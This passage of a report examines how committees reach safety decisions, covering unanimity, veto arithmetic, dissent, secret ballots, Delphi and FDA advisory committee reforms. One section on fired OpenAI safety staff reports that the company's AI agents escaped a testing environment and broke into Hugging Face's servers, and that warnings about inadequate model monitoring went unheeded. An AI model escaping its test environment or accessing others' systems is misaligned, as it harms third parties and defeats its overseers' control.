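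Honest discussion is also harder under unanimity when members want different things. A lenient reviewer may withhold a bad test result if a stricter colleague would veto because of it. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, show that unanimity can support full sharing of information only if members know they all have the same preferences. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

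Experiments support parts of both sides. In 2000, Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey had groups of three and six guess which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each member first privately saw one ball from the jar. When the guess that stood for conviction required a unanimous vote, many people voted for it even though their own ball suggested the other jar, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But unanimity produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule. Some groups held a straw poll before the vote. According to Gerardi and Yariv, members mostly revealed what they had seen, though less fully than Coughlan's theory predicts.

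In a 2011 experiment, Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv compared simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity, with and without free discussion before the vote. Some groups had members with the same interests, and others had members whose interests conflicted. The rules led to clearly different outcomes when members could not talk. Discussion removed most of that difference and improved decisions under every rule, and people generally told the truth about their evidence.

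This is encouraging for committees that talk openly, but evidence was easy to share in the experiments. Each member's evidence was one coloured ball, which takes a few words to report and needs no interpretation. In a real committee, a member may not realise that a detail on page 90 of a document matters, and may be penalised for raising it.

Requiring unanimity does not necessarily slow a group down. Gerardi and Yariv report that Blinder and Morgan, in their urn experiment, found no significant difference in how long groups waited before deciding, whether they decided by majority or had to be unanimous.

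### When several actors can each act alone

Parallel approval often arises without planning. If ten laboratories can each publish instructions for making a dangerous virus, the instructions become public as soon as one of them does. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that such actions happen more often than they should, even if every actor cares only about the common good. Each actor makes some error in judging the action's value, and the one who overestimates it most is the most likely to go ahead. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

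The problem grows with the number of actors. If each wrongly judges a harmful action to be safe with probability 0.2, independently of the others, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 49 per cent with three actors, 67 per cent with five and 89 per cent with ten. Examples on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, include the introduction of rabbits to Australia, leaks about weapons technology, and attempts by single countries to cool the climate.

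Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the problem with the winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. A bidder who knows this should bid lower, and someone who can act alone should be similarly cautious. Suppose three companies that judge as accurately as the reviewers above can each release the same product, and half of such products are safe. If only one company thinks the product is safe, the odds of safety are 4.5 ÷ 8 ÷ 8, or about 0.07 to 1, so that company should conclude that the product has a 93 per cent chance of being unsafe.

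Strategic voting under unanimity relies on the same reasoning but leads to the opposite behaviour. A member's vote affects the outcome only when everyone else approves, which gives the member reason to approve more readily. An actor whose choice matters only when everyone else holds back has reason to hold back too.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone in such situations. Actors could share their evidence before anyone acts, follow the group's judgement, or allow for the likelihood that they are the most optimistic. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral action has often been beneficial, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. The objection is strongest for actions whose harm people can undo, such as publishing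 a mistaken scientific theory. It is weaker for actions like introducing rabbits to Australia, which has not managed to get rid of them.

The curse also limits what a strict rule inside one organisation can achieve. If five companies each required unanimous approval from three independent reviewers, each company would approve a given unsafe product only 0.8 per cent of the time. But if all five developed the same product and their errors were independent, at least one would approve it 3.9 per cent of the time.

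### When a veto is worth its cost

A veto is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds the value it destroys. Let *s* be the probability that a product is safe, *G* the gain from releasing a safe one, and *L* the loss from releasing an unsafe one. Suppose the veto lowers the probability that an unsafe product passes by *u* and the probability that a safe one passes by *f*. If operating the veto costs *c* per product, it pays when

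(1 − *s*) × *u* × *L* > *s* × *f* × *G* + *c*.

When three independent reviewers who vote on their own evidence switch from a two-thirds vote to unanimity, *u* is 0.104 − 0.008, or 0.096, and *f* is 0.972 − 0.729, or 0.243. If half of all products are safe and *c* is zero, unanimity is the better rule when *L* is more than about 2.5 times *G*. The reviewer with the failed test worked out the same figure for the odds of safety, because both calculations concern whether to release a product that two reviewers have passed and one has failed. If 90 per cent of products are safe, *L* has to be more than about 23 times *G*.

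Giving everyone a veto becomes much harder to justify as a committee grows. Under the conditions in Sah and Stiglitz's 1988 paper, unanimity is the best rule for three such reviewers if the expected loss from unsafe products, (1 − *s*) × *L*, is at least 2.5 times the expected gain from safe ones, *s* × *G*. The figure rises to 11 times for four reviewers and 51 times for five.

Giving one additional person a veto is often better than requiring unanimity. Suppose the three reviewers keep their two-thirds vote, but a fourth, equally accurate and independent, can block anything they approve. Unsafe products then pass 2.1 per cent of the time and safe ones 87.5 per cent. If 90 per cent of products are safe, adding the veto is worthwhile when the loss from approving an unsafe product is more than about 10.5 times the gain from approving a safe one. This threshold is less than half the one for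 requiring unanimity among the original three.

The result depends on how well the fourth reviewer catches the others' mistakes. If she relies on their test report, she may block only 20 per cent of the unsafe products they approve instead of 80 per cent. If she still blocks 10 per cent of the safe ones, the loss must be at least about 42 times the gain to justify her veto. If she repeats the committee's verdict half the time and judges independently otherwise, both *u* and *f* fall by half. The required ratio stays at 10.5 if the veto costs nothing, but the benefit halves and may no longer cover the cost of employing her.

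Many vetoes only postpone a decision. Some AI companies, for example, have a body that can delay a model's release. If a blocked product goes through another month of tests and is then released if it proves safe, a mistaken veto delays the release by a month. *G* is then the value of that month, so a much smaller loss can justify the veto. A veto prevents less harm if a competitor would release an equally dangerous product anyway. If there is an even chance that a competitor would cause the same loss, the veto prevents an expected loss of only half of *L*, and the fourth reviewer's veto is worthwhile only when *L* is more than 21 times *G*.

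## Dissent, secret ballots and other ways to run a committee

A voting rule can only combine what the voters know. If one member has seen a worrying test result and never mentions it, the others will vote without knowing about it, whatever majority the rule requires. Much of the research on how to run a committee is therefore about getting such members to speak and the others to listen.

### What only one member knows

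Suppose three reviewers must decide whether to approve a product. There are three reasons to approve it and six to refuse it, all equally strong. All three reviewers know the reasons to approve. Each also knows two reasons to refuse that the others don't know. Each therefore counts three reasons for and two against, and favours approval. If they pooled their knowledge, they would count six reasons against and three for, and would refuse.

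Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a task in which the best option looks inferior to each member and becomes clear only when they combine what they know. Pooling information here reverses the members' initial lean, whereas it strengthened their lean in the earlier example of nine arguments about a gamble.

Garold Stasser and William Titus published the first experiment of this kind in 1985. Groups of four students chose among three candidates for student body president, one of whom was better than the others. When every member read all the facts, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers scattered his strengths among the members, only 18 per cent chose him, although the members of each group together had the same facts.

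Part of the explanation is that a fact known to more people has more chances to be mentioned. Suppose each reviewer mentions each fact they know with probability 0.4. A fact known to all three comes up with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 0.784, while a fact known to one comes up with probability 0.4. On average, the discussion will include 2.35 of the three shared reasons to approve and 2.4 of the six unshared reasons to refuse, so the evidence will sound evenly balanced. Adding members who know only the shared facts widens the gap. In a committee of nine, a fact known to everyone comes up 99 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a fact known to one member.

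Members also judge new facts in light of the option they already prefer. Experiments on this tendency suggest that almost half of all groups would miss a hidden profile even if they exchanged every relevant fact.

In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy Lauretta McLeod combined 65 studies from 25 years of this research. Groups mentioned far more shared facts than unshared ones, a difference of about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. This gap overstates the damage from poor discussion, because members with full information can often see the answer before anyone speaks. Groups decided better when they mentioned more of their unshared facts, but the share of the conversation spent on those facts mattered less. Whether groups met online or in person made no difference.

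Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, analysed 100 human groups that discussed a well-known logic puzzle by text. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message. Average accuracy rose in 41 groups and fell in four, so discussion helped. But agreement was a poor sign of success, since 11 groups agreed on the right answer and 13 on a wrong one.

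In *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) identify two ways a group can improve its work on the evidence, by doing it more intensively and with less bias. Both apply to the group's discussion and to each member's own thinking. The procedures below act on either intensity or bias, and not all of them produce better decisions.

| Procedure | More accurate decisions? | Other effects |
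|---|---|---|
| Private written judgments first | Yes, for numerical estimates | Can harden opinions if members announce their preferences |
| Leader speaks last | Little direct evidence | More options when leaders hold back |
| Secret ballot | Unclear | Less conformity, less accountability |
| Assigned devil's advocate | Often, in the laboratory | More personal friction |
| Sincere dissenter | Yes, even if the dissenter is wrong | More balanced search for information |
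| Delphi method | Usually, compared with ordinary meetings | Opinions converge |
| Premortem | Not shown | More reasons for failure, less confidence |

Nearly all the evidence on accuracy comes from laboratories, where the experimenter knows the right answer. The textbook chapter *Group Decision Making* warns that laboratory groups usually get more information than real ones, and that people tend to judge real decisions by how they turned out instead of by what the group knew at the time.

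### Writing first and speaking in order

In 1973, David Gustafson and colleagues compared several ways of estimating probabilities. Estimates were most accurate when group members wrote down their own, discussed them and then estimated again in private. Groups that only talked before estimating were less accurate.

A calculation shows why writing first can help. Suppose a committee's chair is right 65 per cent of the time and its four other members are right 60 per cent of the time, each on separate evidence. They speak in turn, and each gives the answer that seems likelier after hearing the earlier speakers, relying on their own evidence if both answers seem equally likely. If the chair speaks first, the others should all defer, because the chair's evidence is better than any one of theirs, and the committee is then right 65 per cent of the time.

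If the chair speaks last, the share of correct decisions rises to 68 per cent. It rises no further because once the first two speakers agree, the later ones have good reason to follow them. If all five members write down their answers before anyone speaks and the majority decides, the share is 70 per cent.

The ancient Sanhedrin had its junior judges speak first in capital cases, and many management guides advise chairs to do the same with junior members. There is little direct evidence that this works. In the experiments by Flowers and Leana, groups discussed more solutions when leaders did not press their own, but those leaders differed in their whole manner, not just in when they spoke. Speaking last may achieve very little if the chair's expression has already shown disapproval of what others said.

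Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that people who learned their colleagues' preferences at the start paid less attention to the facts that followed and were less likely to solve a hidden profile. A chair who collects written views should therefore circulate the facts and estimates in them before revealing who favours what.

### Secret ballots

The case for secret ballots rests mainly on conformity research. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several accomplices had given the same wrong answer aloud. Participants who answered aloud gave that wrong answer on about 37 per cent of the trials, compared with about 12.5 per cent for those who wrote their answers privately.

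A secret ballot would probably reduce this kind of conformity, but it may not improve a committee's decisions. In the example of the three reviewers, a secret ballot before discussion would produce a unanimous vote for approval, because each of them honestly favours it. A ballot counts opinions without revealing the evidence behind them. It also gives members less reason to be careful, since nobody has to defend a secret vote. In the prison-riot experiment by 't Hart and colleagues, groups whose members expected to answer for their decisions took fewer risks.

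The US Federal Reserve provides some evidence from a real committee, although it concerns secrecy from the public, not from colleagues. In 1993, members of its interest-rate committee learned that transcripts of their meetings existed and would become public after a delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) also found more conformity, but better preparation too, and their measure of members' influence suggested that the better preparation mattered more.

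Committee members can vote at the same moment and then explain their votes by name, much as the FDA's advisory committees now do. This prevents members from copying earlier votes and still requires everyone to give a reason. It does not protect a member who fears punishment for the vote itself.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Janis recommended that groups guard against groupthink by assigning someone as devil's advocate to argue against their preferred option. Charles Schwenk pooled laboratory experiments in 1990 and found that people made better decisions when they received a critique along with an expert's plan than when they received the plan alone. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate also made better decisions than groups that discussed a hidden profile freely. However, the groups with a devil's advocate had more personal conflict, which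 could make a good decision harder to carry out, and the benefit may shrink when the facts pointing to the best option are harder to find.

Part of the problem is that everyone knows the advocate is acting. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared role-players with people who sincerely held an unpopular view. The sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking. People who listened to a role-player tended to think of more arguments for what they already believed. The experiments measured the content and originality of people's thoughts, so they do not show that sincere dissent leads to more correct decisions.

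In a 2002 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three. In some groups, all the members favoured the same option, while others had a genuine minority. The researchers also gave some groups a devil's advocate. Groups tended to look for information that supported the option they already preferred, and genuine disagreement reduced this bias more than the assigned advocate did.

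The second experiment, from 2006, gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile with four job candidates. Groups whose members all began by favouring the same wrong candidate almost never chose the right one. Groups that began divided chose the right one significantly more often, even when no member had initially favoured that candidate, and more often still when one member had. Divided groups did better mainly because they discussed the evidence more intensively, and partly because their discussion was less one-sided.

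A dissenter can therefore be useful without being right. This is some of the best evidence that disagreement improves accuracy, but it applies to cases where members have relevant facts they haven't shared and the group's first impression is wrong. If the majority is right and everyone already knows the facts, a long argument may only waste time. A committee can't order anyone to disagree sincerely, but it can choose members with different views before a case arrives, or ask someone who has already expressed doubts to present them.

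### The Delphi method

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, panel members usually don't meet. A coordinator sends them all the same questions, collects the answers and returns an anonymous summary, sometimes with the reasons members gave. Members then revise their answers privately. After two or more rounds, the coordinator takes the average or median as the panel's answer. Members don't know which opinion belongs to the most senior person, and they can change their answers without losing face.

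Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the Delphi experiments in 1999. Delphi was more accurate than ordinary discussion in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. Compared with averaging the opinions of people who had not exchanged views, it was more accurate in twelve studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. It showed no consistent advantage over other structured methods, and Gustafson and colleagues had found it the worst of the procedures they tested.

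Agreement within a Delphi panel is weak evidence of accuracy, because members may just move toward the median reported in the summary. The content of the summary seems to matter. In their own experiment, Rowe and Wright found that people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less than people who saw only numbers, but their changes were more often improvements.

Delphi suits questions with a numerical answer, such as the chance that a product will cause serious harm, but it cannot settle how much harm is acceptable.

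### Premortems

In a premortem, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, the leader tells the group to imagine that its plan has already failed badly. Each member then writes down reasons for the failure, and the group goes through them. The exercise gives people with private doubts an excuse to mention them, since everyone has the same assignment. *Guiding Effective Group Decision-Making Strategies*, a guide from the consultancy The Decision Lab, recommends ten-minute premortems.

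In a 1989 study, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as certain, but they did not test whether the reasons were correct. Advocates of the premortem often make a stronger claim that goes back to this study, that imagining a failure as certain makes people 30 per cent better at identifying its causes. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had people assess a plan for a flu outbreak, and a premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other kinds of critique did.

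Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. A premortem lowers confidence in sound plans as well as bad ones, and it is one-sided by design, since nobody imagines what would go wrong if the committee refused. A committee that is already too cautious should perhaps imagine that its refusal was the mistake.

### What dissent costs the dissenter

The person who objects usually bears all the harm of objecting and gets only a share of the benefit. Suppose five members would each lose 20 if a bad product went ahead, and an objection would lower the chance of that by 10 percentage points. The objection is worth 10 to the group but only 2 to the objector. If she would lose 3 in goodwill by speaking, she will stay silent out of self-interest, although the group would be 7 better off if she spoke.

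Stanley Schachter showed in 1951 that groups penalize dissenters. Student clubs discussed how to treat a young delinquent, and in each group one of Schachter's accomplices kept arguing for a view the others rejected. Members at first talked to him more than to anyone else, trying to change his mind. Afterwards they rated him the least desirable member and nominated him for the dullest committee. An accomplice who began by dissenting and then came to agree fared about as well as one who had agreed from the start, so the groups punished only persistent disagreement.

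A secret ballot can protect a committee member for one vote, but it does little for the engineers and researchers who have to report problems under their own names. These employees may lose more than goodwill by speaking up. If they keep quiet, the committee can't learn what they know by changing its own procedures.

### The dismissed OpenAI employees

A dispute at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether employees can speak freely. In July 2026, the company disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI let two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident.

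Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. On 8 October the three published a letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, which oversee safety. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* says that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

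OpenAI rejects their account of the dismissals. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later said it had found a pattern of misconduct. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that OpenAI accused all three of breaking its policies more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

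The two sides' accounts differ for each person.

| Employee | Reason the employee says OpenAI gave | The employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported an accidental click within minutes |

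OpenAI has not published specific reasons, so outsiders cannot compare these versions with its own. Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked the company in a letter of 29 October what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes reports that OpenAI had checked the personal phones of the three and found disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Disappearing messages would make it harder to establish what anyone had shared, but they do not show that the shared information was confidential.

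The two sides disagree about both the facts and the rules. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still writing its policies on the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way, and that they followed the norms of the time. OpenAI calls the policies clear. Both sides could be sincere if staff had routinely worked around a written rule that nobody enforced. Proof that Korbak and colleagues broke a rule would not settle whether OpenAI punished them for pressing safety concerns, as Balesni believes, because a company can enforce a genuine rule selectively.

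No one outside the company knows how widespread the fear is, either. The three were describing colleagues they no longer worked with, and they had an interest in how people saw their dismissal. But their claim could be true even if they were justly dismissed, because employees who cannot tell which conversations led to the dismissals could avoid conversations that the company wants them to have. An anonymous survey by someone independent of management would be better evidence than either side's statements.

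The House members' letter also cites a *New York Times* report that two employees told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that slowing the testing down would put release dates at risk. If that account is right, the warning reached people who could act on it, and the failure came afterwards.

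## FDA advisory committees as a precedent

Inside an AI company, the people who hear a safety warning usually work for the firm that wants to release the model. The FDA, which decides whether companies may sell drugs and medical devices in the United States, asks outside experts to question the evidence and vote in public. Transcripts of the meetings go back decades, so researchers can study these votes in unusual detail.

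### Who sits and what they vote on

The FDA has used advisory committees systematically since 1972. Urfalino and Costa (2010) report in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees* that the agency convenes them when the data make a decision difficult or the drug or disease is controversial. A standard drug committee has 11 members, who serve four-year terms and specialise in an area such as heart disease. One member represents consumers, and a drug industry representative takes part but cannot vote. The FDA has also appointed patient representatives since 1991.

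The FDA can add temporary members for a particular meeting. They made up half of the participants at the 88 meetings covered by *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. The agency therefore chooses much of the panel after it knows which drug is on the agenda.

The FDA writes the questions for its advisory committees. Members first read briefing documents from the agency and the company. At the meeting, which usually lasts a day, both sides present their analyses and members of the public can speak. The committee then discusses two to six questions, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and its members vote yes or no, or abstain, on some or all of them. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) asks staff to avoid leading questions and reserves the final decision for the agency.

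### The 2007 voting reform

Until 2007, members voted aloud, one after another, and gave their reasons. In 1999, when the chair asked one member to vote first on the painkiller Vioxx, the member replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

The manufacturer withdrew Vioxx in 2004, and critics accused the FDA of being too accommodating to the industry. The following year, a committee narrowly favoured letting the drug return to the market, and it emerged that 10 of the 32 members had financial ties to drug companies. Critics also suspected that members followed one another, to the companies' benefit. Urfalino and Costa collected 38 votes from before the reform, of which 17 were unanimous.

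Since August 2007, all members have voted at the same time, first by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons. Each member's vote then goes on the public record, and members can explain their choices. The FDA rejected secret ballots because it wanted to know which expert held which opinion.

*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) uses the change to measure herding, in which members set aside their own evidence to follow earlier votes. The data cover 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Under sequential voting, 48 per cent of the questions ended in a unanimous vote, compared with 29 per cent under simultaneous voting. Experts may also agree because the evidence is clear, so Newham and Midjord built a statistical model to separate such agreement from herding.

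In the model, each member has private evidence about the drug and needs a certain level of confidence before voting yes. Some members rely only on their own evidence, while others also learn from the votes before theirs. The model estimates how many members there are of each kind from the order of yes and no votes. It uses the simultaneous votes to show how members behave when they cannot see one another's choices.

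Forty-eight per cent of members were open to influence, and a member's private evidence pointed the wrong way about 20 per cent of the time. Suppose, to simplify, that a drug is initially as likely to be good as bad, and one member's own evidence is against it at odds of 4 to 1. Two colleagues have already voted yes, each on separate, equally reliable evidence. The combined odds are 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or 4 to 1 in favour, which is a probability of 80 per cent. The average member needed to be about 58 per cent sure before voting yes, so this one should vote yes. The FDA then sees three yes votes, but not that one member's evidence was against the drug.

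Newham and Midjord estimate that 9 per cent of sequential votes were herd votes of this kind. The figure is much lower than the share of members open to influence because earlier votes often agreed with what a member already thought. Temporary members were more open to influence than regular ones (55 per cent compared with 38 per cent).

The estimates depend on the model, which does not separately account for what members learn from discussion. Chan and Markou, in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, examined 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 and found that the discussion changed as well. They used software that places words with similar meanings close together, and measured the spread of the words spoken at each meeting. After the reform, discussions covered a wider range of subjects, quieter members spoke relatively more, and members put a larger share of the questions to one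 another. Chan and Markou argue that people who expect to hear their colleagues' votes and reasons before voting have less need to question them beforehand.

They attribute just over half of the fall in unanimity to this broader discussion. The remaining effect was not statistically significant, but it was almost as large, so their data do not rule out substantial herding.

*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, an older study, examined votes on heart devices between 1997 and 2005 and found that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. If members were simply herding, later speakers would be in the minority less often. However, the study left out unanimous votes, where herding would have been complete.

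Besides changing the order of voting, the reform ended oral voting, which had let members qualify their answers. Urfalino and Costa (2015), in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, argue that researchers have underestimated this loss. A member who would once have said "yes, with a stronger warning" now has to press a button. The FDA also tightened its conflict-of-interest rules around the same time.

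### Risk and accuracy after the reform

None of these studies measures a choice shift, because nobody recorded members' views before they met. The votes do roughly indicate whether sequential voting favoured approval. In Newham and Midjord's data, the average share of yes votes fell from 66 per cent before the reform to 61 per cent after it. But in Chan and Markou's sample, the share of new drugs that committees recommended rose from 67 per cent to 72 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Herding seems to have made majorities larger without clearly making committees more willing to recommend approval.

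Chan and Markou also checked what later happened to drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. They counted withdrawals for safety or effectiveness, and boxed warnings, the most serious warnings the FDA requires on a label.

| What happened after approval | Sequential voting | Simultaneous voting |
|---|---|---|
| Drug left the market | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drug without a boxed warning later received one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
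| Drug with a boxed warning later received a stronger one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

Safety problems have had more time to emerge in older drugs. When Chan and Markou adjusted for this and for the features of each meeting, only the fall in new boxed warnings remained significant. Eleven withdrawals are too few to support a firm conclusion. Every committee switched at once, so there is no comparison group, and anything else that improved drug safety after 2007 could explain the result. Still, the fall did not come from committees refusing more drugs. This is some of the only evidence from real committees that a voting procedure affects false approvals. Researchers cannot measure false refusals in the same way, because drugs that the FDA rejects rarely reach patients.

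### How often the FDA follows the vote

The two main studies of how often the FDA agrees with its advisory committees seem to contradict each other about which is stricter. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation 22 per cent of the time, and was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those cases. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 drug committee meetings from 2010 to 2021, not all of which included a vote. They found that the FDA followed 88 per cent of the votes they could assess, and that it was usually more lenient than the committee when it disagreed.

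Most of the contradiction comes from how long the researchers followed the FDA's decisions. Zhang and colleagues looked at what the FDA did within a year. Daval and colleagues counted new-drug approvals both after a year and up to 30 November 2022, and the direction of their result reverses between the two cutoffs.

| Votes on new drugs, 2010–2021 | Within one year | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
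| Approved after a positive vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Approved after a negative vote | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| FDA stricter than the committee | 22 drugs | 5 drugs |
| FDA more lenient than the committee | 8 drugs | 20 drugs |

(The later figures leave out eight votes that a second vote on the same drug replaced.) The FDA often delayed before approving drugs that a committee had supported. Among drugs that eventually won approval, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. Companies may have produced better evidence in that time, and if so, many approvals after a negative vote may not have overruled the committee on the evidence it had seen. But the FDA seldom asked the committee to look at the new evidence.

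Some approvals went directly against committee advice. Committees voted to wait for the results of further trials of the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both before the results arrived.

"Stricter" also means different things for new and existing products. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, gives the counts behind the study by Zhang and colleagues. On new products, the FDA was stricter than the committee 48 times and more lenient eight times. But after 27 meetings about safety measures for products already on sale, it failed to act within a year on 12 recommendations for steps such as new warnings. In both cases, the agency tended to leave things as they were for longer than its advisers wanted, which looks more like slowness to change than a consistent attitude to risk.

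High agreement between the FDA and its advisory committees does not show that the committees influence the agency. Daval and colleagues note that advisers may persuade the FDA, predict what it would have done anyway, or sit on panels that it has arranged to favour the answer it wants. Members also hear the views of FDA reviewers before they vote. After adjusting for other features of the case, Newham and Midjord found that members were about 18 percentage points more likely to vote yes when the reviewers were favourable than when they were neutral, and 14 points less likely when the reviewers were unfavourable. The reviewers may have swayed the members, or both groups may have responded to the same evidence.

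### Members' financial ties

Financial ties to drug companies affect votes less consistently than critics of the Vioxx committee feared. Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed almost 16,000 votes from about 380 meetings over 15 years. According to The Milbank Quarterly (2016), members with ties to only one firm showed signs of bias, but members with ties to several did not. This may be because an expert who advises many companies doesn't depend on any of them.

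The results also depend on how a conflict of interest is defined. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow measure. When they used a broader measure, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. Characteristics such as a member's level of expertise predicted votes better than conflicts did.

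Patient and consumer representatives can have indirect ties to drug companies through advocacy groups that accept industry money. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, checked 234 meetings held between 2013 and 2022. At 38 per cent of them, at least one such representative was active in an advocacy group that drug companies funded, and at 11 per cent the donors included the company whose drug was under review. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties affected votes.

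In Newham and Midjord's model, patient representatives vote yes once they are 49 per cent sure that yes is the right answer, while consumer representatives need to be 67 per cent sure. Patient representatives may place more value on access to a new treatment. Whatever the reason, the choice of members affects how much risk a committee accepts, even if nobody is corrupt and discussion doesn't change anyone's mind.

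### Aducanumab

The best-known disagreement between the FDA and one of its committees concerns aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. In 2020, the FDA asked its committee on nervous-system drugs for advice. The evidence that the drug slowed mental decline was weak, but patients had no good alternative. Ten of the 11 members voted against the drug, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021*.

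The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 through accelerated approval, which allows the agency to approve a drug before trials have confirmed a benefit, based on a measure that is reasonably likely to predict one. The measure was a reduction in amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain. The committee had mainly considered whether the trials showed that the drug worked, so the agency approved it on grounds that the members had not voted on.

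Three advisers resigned in protest. One of them was Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor and co-author of the study by Daval and colleagues, who said it might be the worst FDA approval decision he could remember. Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions* recounts that many doctors would not prescribe the drug because of its side effects and the lack of evidence that it helped. Biogen had pulled the drug by the start of 2024.

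Goizueta Business School treats this outcome as proof that the FDA was wrong. Poor sales are weak evidence of that, because they reflect doctors' opinions of the drug more than its effect on patients. The stronger criticism is that the agency changed the basis for approval after the vote and did not go back to the committee. The case also does not support the idea that committees are the reckless part of the process, since almost all the members, voting simultaneously, advised against approval, and the agency accepted the risk.

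### The committees in late 2026

The FDA uses its committees much less than it used to. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*, Craven (2022) reports that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone before a committee fell from 59 per cent in 2011 to 6 per cent in 2021. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence about most of the recent approvals, because no committee voted on them.

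Committee votes came into question in 2023, when Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, said that committees did not exist to produce "gladiator votes" and that full-time civil servants should decide on approval, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills. But in a consultancy's survey of 400 current and former committee members, described in BioPharma Dive, 95 per cent favoured keeping votes on a product's benefits and risks.

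FDA committees have continued to vote on individual products. In July 2026, the committee on gene therapies met to vote on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*). But the FDA shut down its arthritis committee in 2025 (Millman, 2026, *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees*). In September 2026, the agency announced a nationwide effort to recruit new committee members (FDA, 2026). It also lacks a permanent head, which some analysts expect to remain true for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

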